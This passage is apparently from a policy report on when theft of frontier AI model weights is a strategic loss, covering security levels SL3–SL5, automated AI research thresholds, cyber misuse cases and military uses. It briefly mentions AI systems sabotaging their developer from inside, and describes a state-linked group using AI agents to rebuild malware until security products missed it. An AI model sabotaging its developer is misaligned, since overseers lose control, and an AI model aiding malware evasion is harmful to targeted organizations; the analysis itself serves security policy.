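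Axios also described officials as worried about the theft of "this work", which could mean the results and methods, not necessarily the weights. The distinction affects which protections would help. The draft SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data would delay the theft of a file of weights for months, but a document of a few megabytes would get through in less than a minute. Stolen weights could still be valuable because a thief could run the model on the same problems, though this would require the same computing power again and might not find the same weaknesses.

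Either theft could cause a lasting loss, because an ordinary software patch can't fix this kind of weakness, and every organization using the affected method has to replace it. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own transitions forward, from several years away to the first half of 2027. A rival that obtained a practical attack today could therefore use it against some targets for years. It could also read messages it had intercepted earlier, and the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data for that purpose.

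Secrecy would add to the value, because someone who decrypts an intercepted message on their own computers leaves no trace on the victim's network. If one of the affected methods is used for digital signatures, a practical attack might also let a state disguise malicious software as a genuine update.

These consequences depend on an attack that someone can run, and neither the agencies nor the companies say one exists. A more basic objection comes from Soghoian, whom Geo News quotes as saying that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign AI companies can do the research that American ones may not. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of the Reuters sources said that some estimates put Chinese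 models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

If those estimates are right, a theft might bring the discovery forward by only about three months. That would be a small advantage for most products, but it could matter a good deal here because defenders are trying to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone can break it. The short gap also makes it unwise to rely on secrecy for long, which supports the agencies' advice to replace the encryption quickly. Soghoian warns, however, that a rushed migration can take important systems down.

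Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If the agency did know, a theft could give a rival an ability that the United States had kept for itself, and the rival could use it against American communications.

### Whether defenders can keep up

For ordinary software flaws, the main argument against treating theft as a strategic loss is that defenders have the same models. A company can use a model to search its own code, write patches and test them. Meserole argues that one of the best responses to AI-enabled attacks is to let defenders use the new abilities first. Google DeepMind is less concerned about hacking partly because it expects something similar.

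After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the model and can use it to look for the flaws the thief is likely to find, an advantage defenders would not have against a human spy. If Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing have already searched a product thoroughly with Mythos Preview, a thief who runs the same model on that product should find fewer flaws. The thief could still find some the partners missed by fine-tuning the model for hacking or searching for longer.

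Finding a flaw also does not protect anyone until people install the fix. WannaCry spread through a flaw that already had a patch. Meserole is most concerned about small operators in water, energy, health care and local government, which often have weak defenses and outdated practices. Skilled attackers may have ignored them because they were not worth the effort, but that could change once a model can carry out most of an attack. ExecutiveGov reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

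Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a Russian espionage group, whose activity is consistent with that of Midnight Blizzard, used Claude to automate much of its work. The group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, when one did, rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders normally make attacks harder by learning to recognize an attacker's tools, but this group could replace its tools with little human effort. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it qualifies its claim that attackers can now move faster than detection improves with "at least in theory".

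The same case suggests that stolen weights would be useful even to states with strong hackers of their own. Russia has such hackers, yet a group linked to its intelligence work chose to run its operations through an American company's servers, where the company could watch and eventually stop it. The group presumably found the model useful enough to accept that risk. With stolen weights, it could have had the same help without the company seeing. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, many connected to Ukraine's government and armed forces. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart.

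The group gained mostly labor. Anthropic argues that commentators pay too much attention to AI writing exploits in bulk, and that the greater danger is attackers carrying out every stage of an operation faster and against more targets. This weakens the comparison between a model and a stock of zero-days, but it does not make the theft less important to a state. Even the top cyber powers can mount only a limited number of operations a year, presumably in part because skilled people are scarce. A state that could run thousands of competent agents might attack far more targets, even if it learned no new techniques.

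Criminal cases give a sense of how fast attacks can be. Anthropic describes one intruder who used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

Many of the methods in these cases were old, such as phishing, using stolen credentials and searching for unpatched systems. Anthropic notes that criminals used them before AI, which has increased the scale and severity of their crimes. If a stolen frontier model only produced more attacks of this kind, the damage could be large without changing the balance between states, because a well-run ministry or power company could still keep many of the attackers out.

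The cases in Anthropic's report, however, involved its less capable models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That may be because the safeguards on those models work, but they would not constrain someone who stole the weights. The attacks recorded so far, which used weaker or supervised models, are therefore a poor guide to what an intelligence service could do with Mythos-class weights on its own machines.

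Offensive cyber capability is a stronger reason to protect a model from states than help with known biological weapons, because strong states evidently want help with cyber offense and can use it. How much they would gain depends heavily on timing. If defenders have already spent months using a model to repair their systems, a state that steals it gets useful labor but will probably find few vulnerabilities that they missed. With a stolen unreleased model, a state may be able to search important software for vulnerabilities before the software's makers do. Unreleased models also found the encryption weaknesses, so a developer that tightens security only when a model goes on sale would act too late.

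## Automated AI research as the line

A stolen hacking model loses value over time because it doesn't improve while defenders keep fixing their software. A stolen model that can do AI research might keep its value much longer, because the thief could use it to build a better one. For this reason, many analysts would reserve the strongest protection for models capable of research automation, which means doing much or all of the work of developing better AI.

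### How one theft could yield several models

Researchers improve a frontier model by proposing changes to its design or training, writing the code, running experiments and deciding from the results what to try next. A state that steals a model that can't do this work gets the product of past research, but still needs its own researchers to improve on it. If the model can do the work, the state can also use it to develop better models, running as many copies as its supply of chips allows.

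Google DeepMind treats a model's ability to do AI research as a risk factor for other dangers. A thief with unrestricted access to a model with this ability could use it to develop more powerful models with dangerous abilities that the stolen one lacked. For example, the thief might develop a model that is useful to a weapons program even if the stolen one is not.

The draft SL5 standard adds an economic reason. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as a company approaches full automation, the value of its best models will come increasingly from doing research inside the company and less from serving customers. A rival can rent a model that is on sale or distill it from its outputs, but theft may be the only way to get a model that the developer keeps to itself. Thiergart and colleagues also expect states to want to stop rivals from having such models, so the standard covers sabotage as well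 as theft.

In June 2026, Anthropic limited how much Claude would help with requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as requests to design AI chips or large training systems. It cited recent models' ability to speed up their own development. At first users could not see when the limits applied, but Anthropic later changed them to match the model's other safeguards. The company also has a commercial motive, since its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. A thief could get around these limits, as it could the others.

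### What protection the texts call for

Thiergart and colleagues call a lab "approaching fully automated AI R&D" a primary use case for SL5, and they want SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that the current generation of AI may be only one or two years from building the next on its own. Both companies benefit when people expect fast progress, but planning a standard that takes years to implement requires some kind of forecast.

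Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model once the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It recommends SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Both levels are higher than the SL2+ it recommends for models that can help with weapons or hacking.

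The gap between SL3 and SL4 reflects how much a thief could do with the weights alone. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from models working within a company's research systems, which a thief would not get by copying the weights, so it sees less reason to accept security that slows its own researchers. Once models can fully automate research, lacking those systems would hold a thief back much less. A thief with enough computing power could then quickly reach abilities far beyond Google DeepMind's other thresholds, which the company says could be catastrophic without an effective defense.

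The company recommends SL4 on the condition that the whole frontier AI field adopts it. If three companies have models that can automate research and only two protect them well, a state can steal the third company's model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses similar reasoning. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models past its research threshold, and says these models should be safe from theft even by teams backed by top-tier states. Anthropic does not promise to provide that level unilaterally, but its own plan includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

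Companies can also use this reasoning to excuse weaker standards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and warned that standards could weaken collectively if companies measure risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind's framework makes this possible, because the company may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This condition makes least sense for the first company to reach the threshold, when there is no other model of the kind to steal. Anthropic has separately committed that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

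Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks SL4 is too low. He argues that once AI makes AI research ten times faster, a developer should have SL5 protection for its weights. He takes this to mean that a top-priority Chinese operation would probably fail to steal them within two years. Soon afterwards, he says, the developer would need the same protection for its training methods and against unauthorized use of the model on its own machines. Protection against unauthorized use matters because an intruder who can secretly run weapons research in the developer's data center does not need to steal the weights.

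A critic with experience in formal security work replied that no known measures would give 80% protection for two years against an effort of that priority. He also doubted that any company would accept the necessary isolation, and preferred to prepare for the aftermath of a theft. RAND's experts were also divided over whether anyone can stop such an operation. His reply is a good argument against relying on SL5, but a weak one for settling on SL4, because SL4 protects only against standard operations. A state would have good reason to make the theft one of its top priorities if the model could help it produce all the model's successors.

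### Anthropic's changing definition

Deciding when a model has reached this threshold has proved harder than deciding how to protect the model. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, partly as an early warning that AI might automate research in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower level for fully automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress.

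Anthropic was not very worried about theft at the lower level. In May 2025 it wrote that the threats there generally involved AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which did not require stolen weights. It now recommends SL4 at a higher threshold, where AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. That threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic currently tests only AI research.

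The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant capabilities. The difference is large because researchers can become twice as productive without capabilities improving twice as fast.

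The July version gives two ways to cross the line. The first is that the models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

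In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. Together these equal a ninefold increase in computing power, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup. Doubling the rate of progress fits two normal years into one, so the effective scaleup for that year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

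The July revision also settled how Anthropic treats AI speedups that are offset by slowdowns elsewhere. If overall progress is steady but would have been far slower without AI, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that the steady trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

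The threshold, as worded in July, could be reached too late to guide a decision about theft. Suppose new ideas are becoming harder to find, and Anthropic keeps up its normal pace only because Claude does half the research. Claude would not meet the threshold by the second route, but a thief would still get all of its help. A thief who started a year behind could also work on problems that leading companies had already solved, and so might not face the same slowdown.

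### How developers measure the speed-up

Developers used to judge this ability mainly by giving models research and engineering tasks and comparing the results with human work. These tests are now nearly useless at Anthropic. By February 2026, its models did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that month that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold then in force, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than the company liked.

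Its February argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The employees thought it could not, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

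METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so the same answer covered both a 40% chance and almost no chance. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that the company was using it to rule the threshold in or out.

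Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure but noted that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also questioned only those whose answers had implied more risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

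METR also doubts that such surveys work at all, because its randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers made it skeptical that people can judge how much AI changes their work. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. One weakness of the review is that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the published text is critical enough to suggest that the company did not use its veto power to soften the findings.

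METR's most important objection for judging a theft is that AI can greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while people still choose the overall direction. Research could then become far faster even though no model had replaced the research staff. A thief with a few good scientists to choose the direction could benefit from this acceleration, but a test that only measures whether AI can replace a whole researcher would miss it.

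Anthropic's July threshold allows for this through its second route, which requires a company to measure its rate of progress. But many of the available figures measure activity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026.

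Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, Webull reports. If that is right, handing most of the coding to AI has less than doubled the speed of research, presumably because much of research is not coding. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though with less confidence than before because more of its tests had saturated. According to Axios, the company was also seeing signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, in a report that also covered an unreleased model, Model 2.

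Google DeepMind also uses its own research progress as evidence. For weapons and hacking, it assumes that an attacker may try harder than the company to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, so its tests need a margin for error. It sees less need for a margin in AI research because it does not expect anyone to put in significantly more effort there than it does. The assumption about effort is fair, but a thief may be less careful, and someone who doesn't review AI-written code or restrict what AI agents can do will see a larger speed-up than a company that does both.

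### Computing power and staff

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because it saves money on computing. That saving mostly disappears if the thief wants to build a successor, because it has to pay for experiments and then for training the new model. The thieves who could afford this are mainly states with large data centers or with AI companies of their own.

The case for state-level protection is stronger for automated AI research than for known biological weapons, because the actors who would gain the most from automating research are also among those most able to steal a model.

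Computing power also limits how much a large research staff can achieve, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose they spend half of a project's time thinking and coding and the other half waiting for results. If AI makes the first half ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the project takes 55% of its former time, so research goes less than twice as fast. A thief with fewer chips than the developer would wait longer for results and gain less.

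Greenblatt accepts part of this point. He distinguishes between a tenfold speed-up in AI software progress and one in only the labor behind it. In the second case, he says, full protection against states may not be the most important thing if other factors are holding progress back, though he would still want SL5. A developer that announces a tenfold speed-up therefore needs to say which it has measured.

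The need for skilled staff protects a developer for a shorter time. While AI does only part of the research, a thief needs the software that connects the models to experiments and people who know how to fit the models into a research program. The thief needs fewer of those people as models come closer to automating research fully. The thief can also steal the software, so the draft SL5 standard protects both the weights and the research and code that could help an adversary develop comparable abilities.

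After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the model and keeps improving it. If it has more chips than the thief, it may pull ahead again, so the theft could narrow the gap without closing it permanently. This is somewhat reassuring for a government that cares mainly about keeping its lead, but less so if no one can defend against a slightly older model that the thief is improving quickly.

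### Recognizing the threshold in time

Google DeepMind's first threshold requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially, so the company can confirm it only after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic's wording is better in this respect because it also counts progress that the company expects. But it may take months to distinguish a doubled rate of progress from the effect of an unusually good model, a large purchase of chips or heavy hiring. During that time, the weights would still have the protection the company chose for a less capable model.

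Strong security also takes time to put in place. The SL5 Task Force aims to let a company reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, assuming it started on the slowest parts years earlier. A company that waited for proof that its model had passed the threshold would be without SL5 security for those six months. If AI had doubled the rate of progress, that period would bring a year's normal progress.

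Earlier warnings would help. METR suggests tracking how efficiently algorithms use computing power over time, and how much a company spends on the various inputs to its research. Anthropic's policy also says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards.

A company can take some SL5 measures on weaker evidence than others. The draft standard concentrates on the slow ones, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chip makers to design protections into their hardware, because a company cannot add them at short notice. Early signs of acceleration could justify starting on these, even though some of the money would be wasted if full automation turned out to be many years away. The company could wait for stronger evidence before cutting its researchers' network off from the outside world.

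## Broad economic and military advantage as the line

A model that could do the work of an AI laboratory could probably also do much of the work of an engineering firm or a military staff. Some analysts therefore think a model becomes a source of national power once it can do most skilled mental work about as well as people can. They think stealing it would then shift the balance of power between states even if it had no special talent for biology or hacking, so they consider it a mistake to look for one dangerous skill. A model this capable is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one far better than people is usually called superintelligence.

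### General ability as national power

A country's strength depends partly on its skilled workers, who take decades to raise and train. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a large collection of capable AI agents could rival such a workforce, which would let a country turn capital into labor. They expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. Stealing a model's weights would give a country the capability but not the chips.

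OpenAI argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. This is a reason to worry about the theft of a model even if it has never designed a weapon. But these economic shifts usually take decades, and a stolen model goes out of date much sooner, so applying the argument to model theft requires some reason to expect faster change.

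Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would also automate physical work, and the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year.

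Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years and destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

The coalition's lead, however, consisted of aircraft, sensors and munitions it had already built, and crews trained with them. A stolen model would be more like a very large staff of designers. Aschenbrenner admits that many frictions could slow things down, but he argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike advances. He also says a lead of only months could be enough, but this depends on AI systems rapidly building better ones, since otherwise the lead would provide only a few months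 of better labor.

### What theft would change

In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China, but that stealing the weights of an AGI would let a rival match trillions of dollars of investment by copying one file. He thought AGI might arrive around 2027. He wanted companies to protect their training methods years before AGI, because he thought these could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

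Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, have a higher level in mind. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the US firm Gladstone AI define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, and they say it would almost certainly need SL5 protection. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and AI researchers. National security professionals among them described how a theft might unfold:

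1. An American company comes noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and copies what it needs to reproduce the work.
3. China secretly sabotages the company's remaining development.
4. Chinese companies finish the project with the stolen technology.

A thief who only copies a model can at best match the victim, but one who also sabotages the victim's training runs may pull ahead. Harris and Harris conclude that until American labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose".

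It is hard to judge how likely this is, because Harris and Harris redacted much of their report and outsiders cannot check the interviews. Insiders at AI companies had earlier told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading model weights, but no such theft has been publicly confirmed. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that they also learned of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data center. The stolen property might have been weights or something much less valuable.

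In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the defense publication War on the Rocks, political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) fears that advanced AGI would give China military and economic superiority and with it a "strategic monopoly on global power". He acknowledges that China might reach that position largely on its own. He proposes three tiers of risk. Companies would keep the weights of intermediate-risk models secret under state-enforced rules. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centers, vet the staff and treat the methods as state secrets.

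Others draw the line much lower. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (The Cipher Brief, 2025), Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of the policy institute IAPS focus on the unreleased models that American companies already had. They argue that stealing these would help China's armed forces, hackers and AI developers, and would help Chinese companies sell similar products at much lower prices.

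That last item is an ordinary commercial loss. Covino and Delaney include it because they see economic strength as part of national security, and point to American accusations that the telecommunications company Huawei used stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs. In a submission to the US government, the think tank Institute for Progress (2025) similarly argued that huge investments in AI infrastructure will achieve much less if adversaries can easily steal the resulting models. Both arguments are reasonable, but they blur the distinction between commercial and strategic loss, because if economic strength counts as national power, any large enough commercial loss to a foreign rival is also a small strategic one.

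### A dispute over whether to protect weights from states

Someone can believe that general AI will decide the balance of power and still oppose SL5. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Yet they call security against superpowers "implausible" and recommend only enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who might leak a model for ideological reasons.

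One of their reasons is the effect on staff. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that excluding these people would drive them abroad and weaken the companies. Harris and Harris regard the companies' dependence on Chinese researchers as a serious espionage risk.

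Their other reason is that a well-protected project might provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their example of how such a conflict might escalate treats stealing weights as the same level of escalation as covertly attacking training runs. They also think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use the model.

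Aschenbrenner argues that even if strict security slowed American companies by 10%, the country would be better off keeping 90% of its progress to itself than having a rival steal all of it. Each company still has a reason to refuse, because it would fall behind its competitors if it adopted such security alone.

The United States would gain little from accepting the delay if China could still steal the best models. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether anyone can stop a top-priority state operation, and also about whether a secure American lead would make conflict less likely.

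### Military work with today's models

These arguments mostly concern future systems, but militaries and their suppliers already find general models useful. In September 2026 Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude for work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The case closest to a state military involved a Chinese defense researcher whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army. The researcher used Claude to build software, which went through 12 versions and had about 16 modules, for planning how to jam an opponent's radars and suppress its air defenses. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The researcher had also connected the software to a model running on an internal network.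 Someone who stole Claude's weights could run Claude on such a network instead.

Much of the work in the other cases was routine for an engineering office. One user in China, probably connected to a defense manufacturer, had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and then criticize each draft as a hostile reviewer would. A group in Yemen working on guided weapons used several instances of Claude in place of software engineers. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

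Intelligence offices are also saving labor. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a single Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious affairs now does work that once took "many teams of analysts." It uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

These cases fit the claim that a model can help a state through general competence, without exceptional skill at weapons. They are weaker evidence of how much stronger the state becomes. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude to do, but it could see little of the weapons programs themselves and had no evidence that the group in Yemen had fielded a working weapon. All six cases also involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos.

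Chinese military researchers have also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own defense systems, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. The finding comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* mentions reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude during the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

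### Tests of intelligence and weapons tasks

Alongside the case studies, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tests how well models do this kind of work. The tests cover finding people from scattered information and writing software that guides a drone, two jobs that have traditionally needed scarce experts.

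In one intelligence test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth investigating. The researchers generated 200 tasks, set in two fictional protest movements. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes on average. The posts were artificial and sometimes repetitive, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting success against real people.

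In another test, the models had to estimate where each of 6,000 real photographs was taken, without using any tools. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometers. In a separate study, the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game, had a median error of 151 kilometers. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around the scene.

In the drone tests, each model wrote flight software, tried it in a simulator, studied the results and revised it. In the guidance test, the drone had to reach a vehicle using only a camera and basic sensors. Each model had five trials per setting, each with 12 launches. In another test, the drone had to drop a weight near a target. The table compares four Claude models with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

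| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph (median error) | 181 km | 37 km | 47 km | 385 km | 384 km |
| Reaching a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Reaching a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Dropping within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |

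No model could reliably reach vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. In another test, the models had to fly a route while someone interfered with the GPS signal. Opus 5 finished within five meters of its destination on about a third of flights when the signal simply dropped out, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

Anthropic regards the results as a minimum, because the models worked alone and a real team could search the internet, correct mistakes and test hardware. But the simulator was much simpler than a battlefield, and the researchers did not measure uplift directly. They also expect materials and manufacturing to remain obstacles in many cases. The tests show that models can do some of the engineering, but not that a country could field better weapons as a result.

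### A line or a slope

Turning this view into a capability threshold requires judging when a model is close enough to AGI, and there is no agreed measure for that. Even definitions of superintelligence differ. Harris and Harris require superiority at all tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require AI to be "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A model that far surpassed humans at everything except one kind of work could meet the second definition but not the first.

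"Near-AGI" is vaguer still. A developer would need to decide which jobs count, which workers to compare the model with, and how much human help to allow. A model that does 90% of an engineer's tasks correctly saves most of the engineer's time if its mistakes are obvious, but may save very little if someone has to check everything to find them. Arnold would judge models by factors such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and usefulness for both civilian and military purposes. He gives no values for these factors and leaves a task force of company executives, scientists and officials to set the boundaries.

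Anthropic's results suggest that one overall score would not be enough to decide whether a model crosses this line. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 5 at identifying where photographs were taken, but Opus 5 was more than twice as good at reaching a moving vehicle. A spy agency and a drone maker might therefore want to steal different models.

Models also become militarily useful well below the frontier. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 53% on the moving-target drop. If every model that could help an army counted as a strategic asset, the category would include openly available models that nobody needs to steal.

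Covino and Delaney avoid the problem of measurement by focusing on whether a company has released the model. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney give a similar reason for concern, which is that abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons design appear first in internal models. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in encryption are one example. Release status is easy to check but a poor guide to how powerful a model is, because failed experiments also go unreleased. Nor does release remove the danger of theft, since losing a powerful closed model can still do harm after it goes on sale.

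Any threshold based on the model alone also ignores the thief's circumstances. Besides chips, a country needs drones to put the software on, and officers and managers who know how to use the results. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that national strength will depend partly on how successfully a country adopts AI, and they emphasize making chips and drones more than being the only state with capable AI.

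Distillation, which uses one model to train smaller, cheaper ones, could reduce the need for chips. Covino and Delaney warn that a thief could distill a stolen model to get around American export controls. Some Chinese military researchers already know the technique. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes a 2024 paper from China's National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on drones, so that the drones could navigate and help select targets without a communications link.

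On the broad view, therefore, the harm from theft rises with a model's capability, with no clear threshold, and probably rises much faster as models approach the ability to replace most skilled workers. This is a good reason to strengthen security as models improve and to have state-level protection ready before AGI arrives, but it is much less help to a company deciding whether this year's model needs SL3 or SL4.

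A government could make the view more precise by measuring a stolen model's effect on particular kinds of work, such as how many intelligence analysts it would replace or how much sooner a weapons program would finish. Claims about these effects would be easier to test than a claim about AGI, but using them would bring back thresholds for specific abilities, which this view was meant to make unnecessary.

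## The case that theft remains mainly a commercial loss

All four proposals rest on the assumption that a stolen model gives the thief something it could not easily get another way. The case against them starts from the opposite assumption. People with different aims make this case, and some of the clearest versions come from writers who still want strong security for weights.

### Open models and distillation as substitutes

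In July 2026 much of the technology industry signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories on its first day, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed later, and Microsoft puts the total at more than 270. Anthropic did not sign (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

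The signatories argue that American leadership will be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether AI spreads through every sector of the economy. They want organizations to use cheap, specialized models for most jobs and save frontier-scale models for the few problems that need them. If they are right, a rival that steals one frontier model gets only a small part of what makes a country strong in AI.

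The letter mentions theft only in passing and does not draw that conclusion. It warns that closed models "can be breached" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It defends distillation as a widely used technique and says that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, which is roughly how a government treats a commercial wrong.

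The argument from substitutes is that a rival can download a model nearly as good as the one it might steal, and can distill some of what is missing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, finds that open models are rapidly catching up with closed ones in performance. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia.

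Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter three days later, and Anthropic published his reply as its position. He accepts that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but says it cannot make them equal or better. He also argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A stolen model would be more like that secret model than like Kimi K3, because only the thief would know it had the stolen model, whereas everyone can study Kimi K3 and prepare for what it can do.

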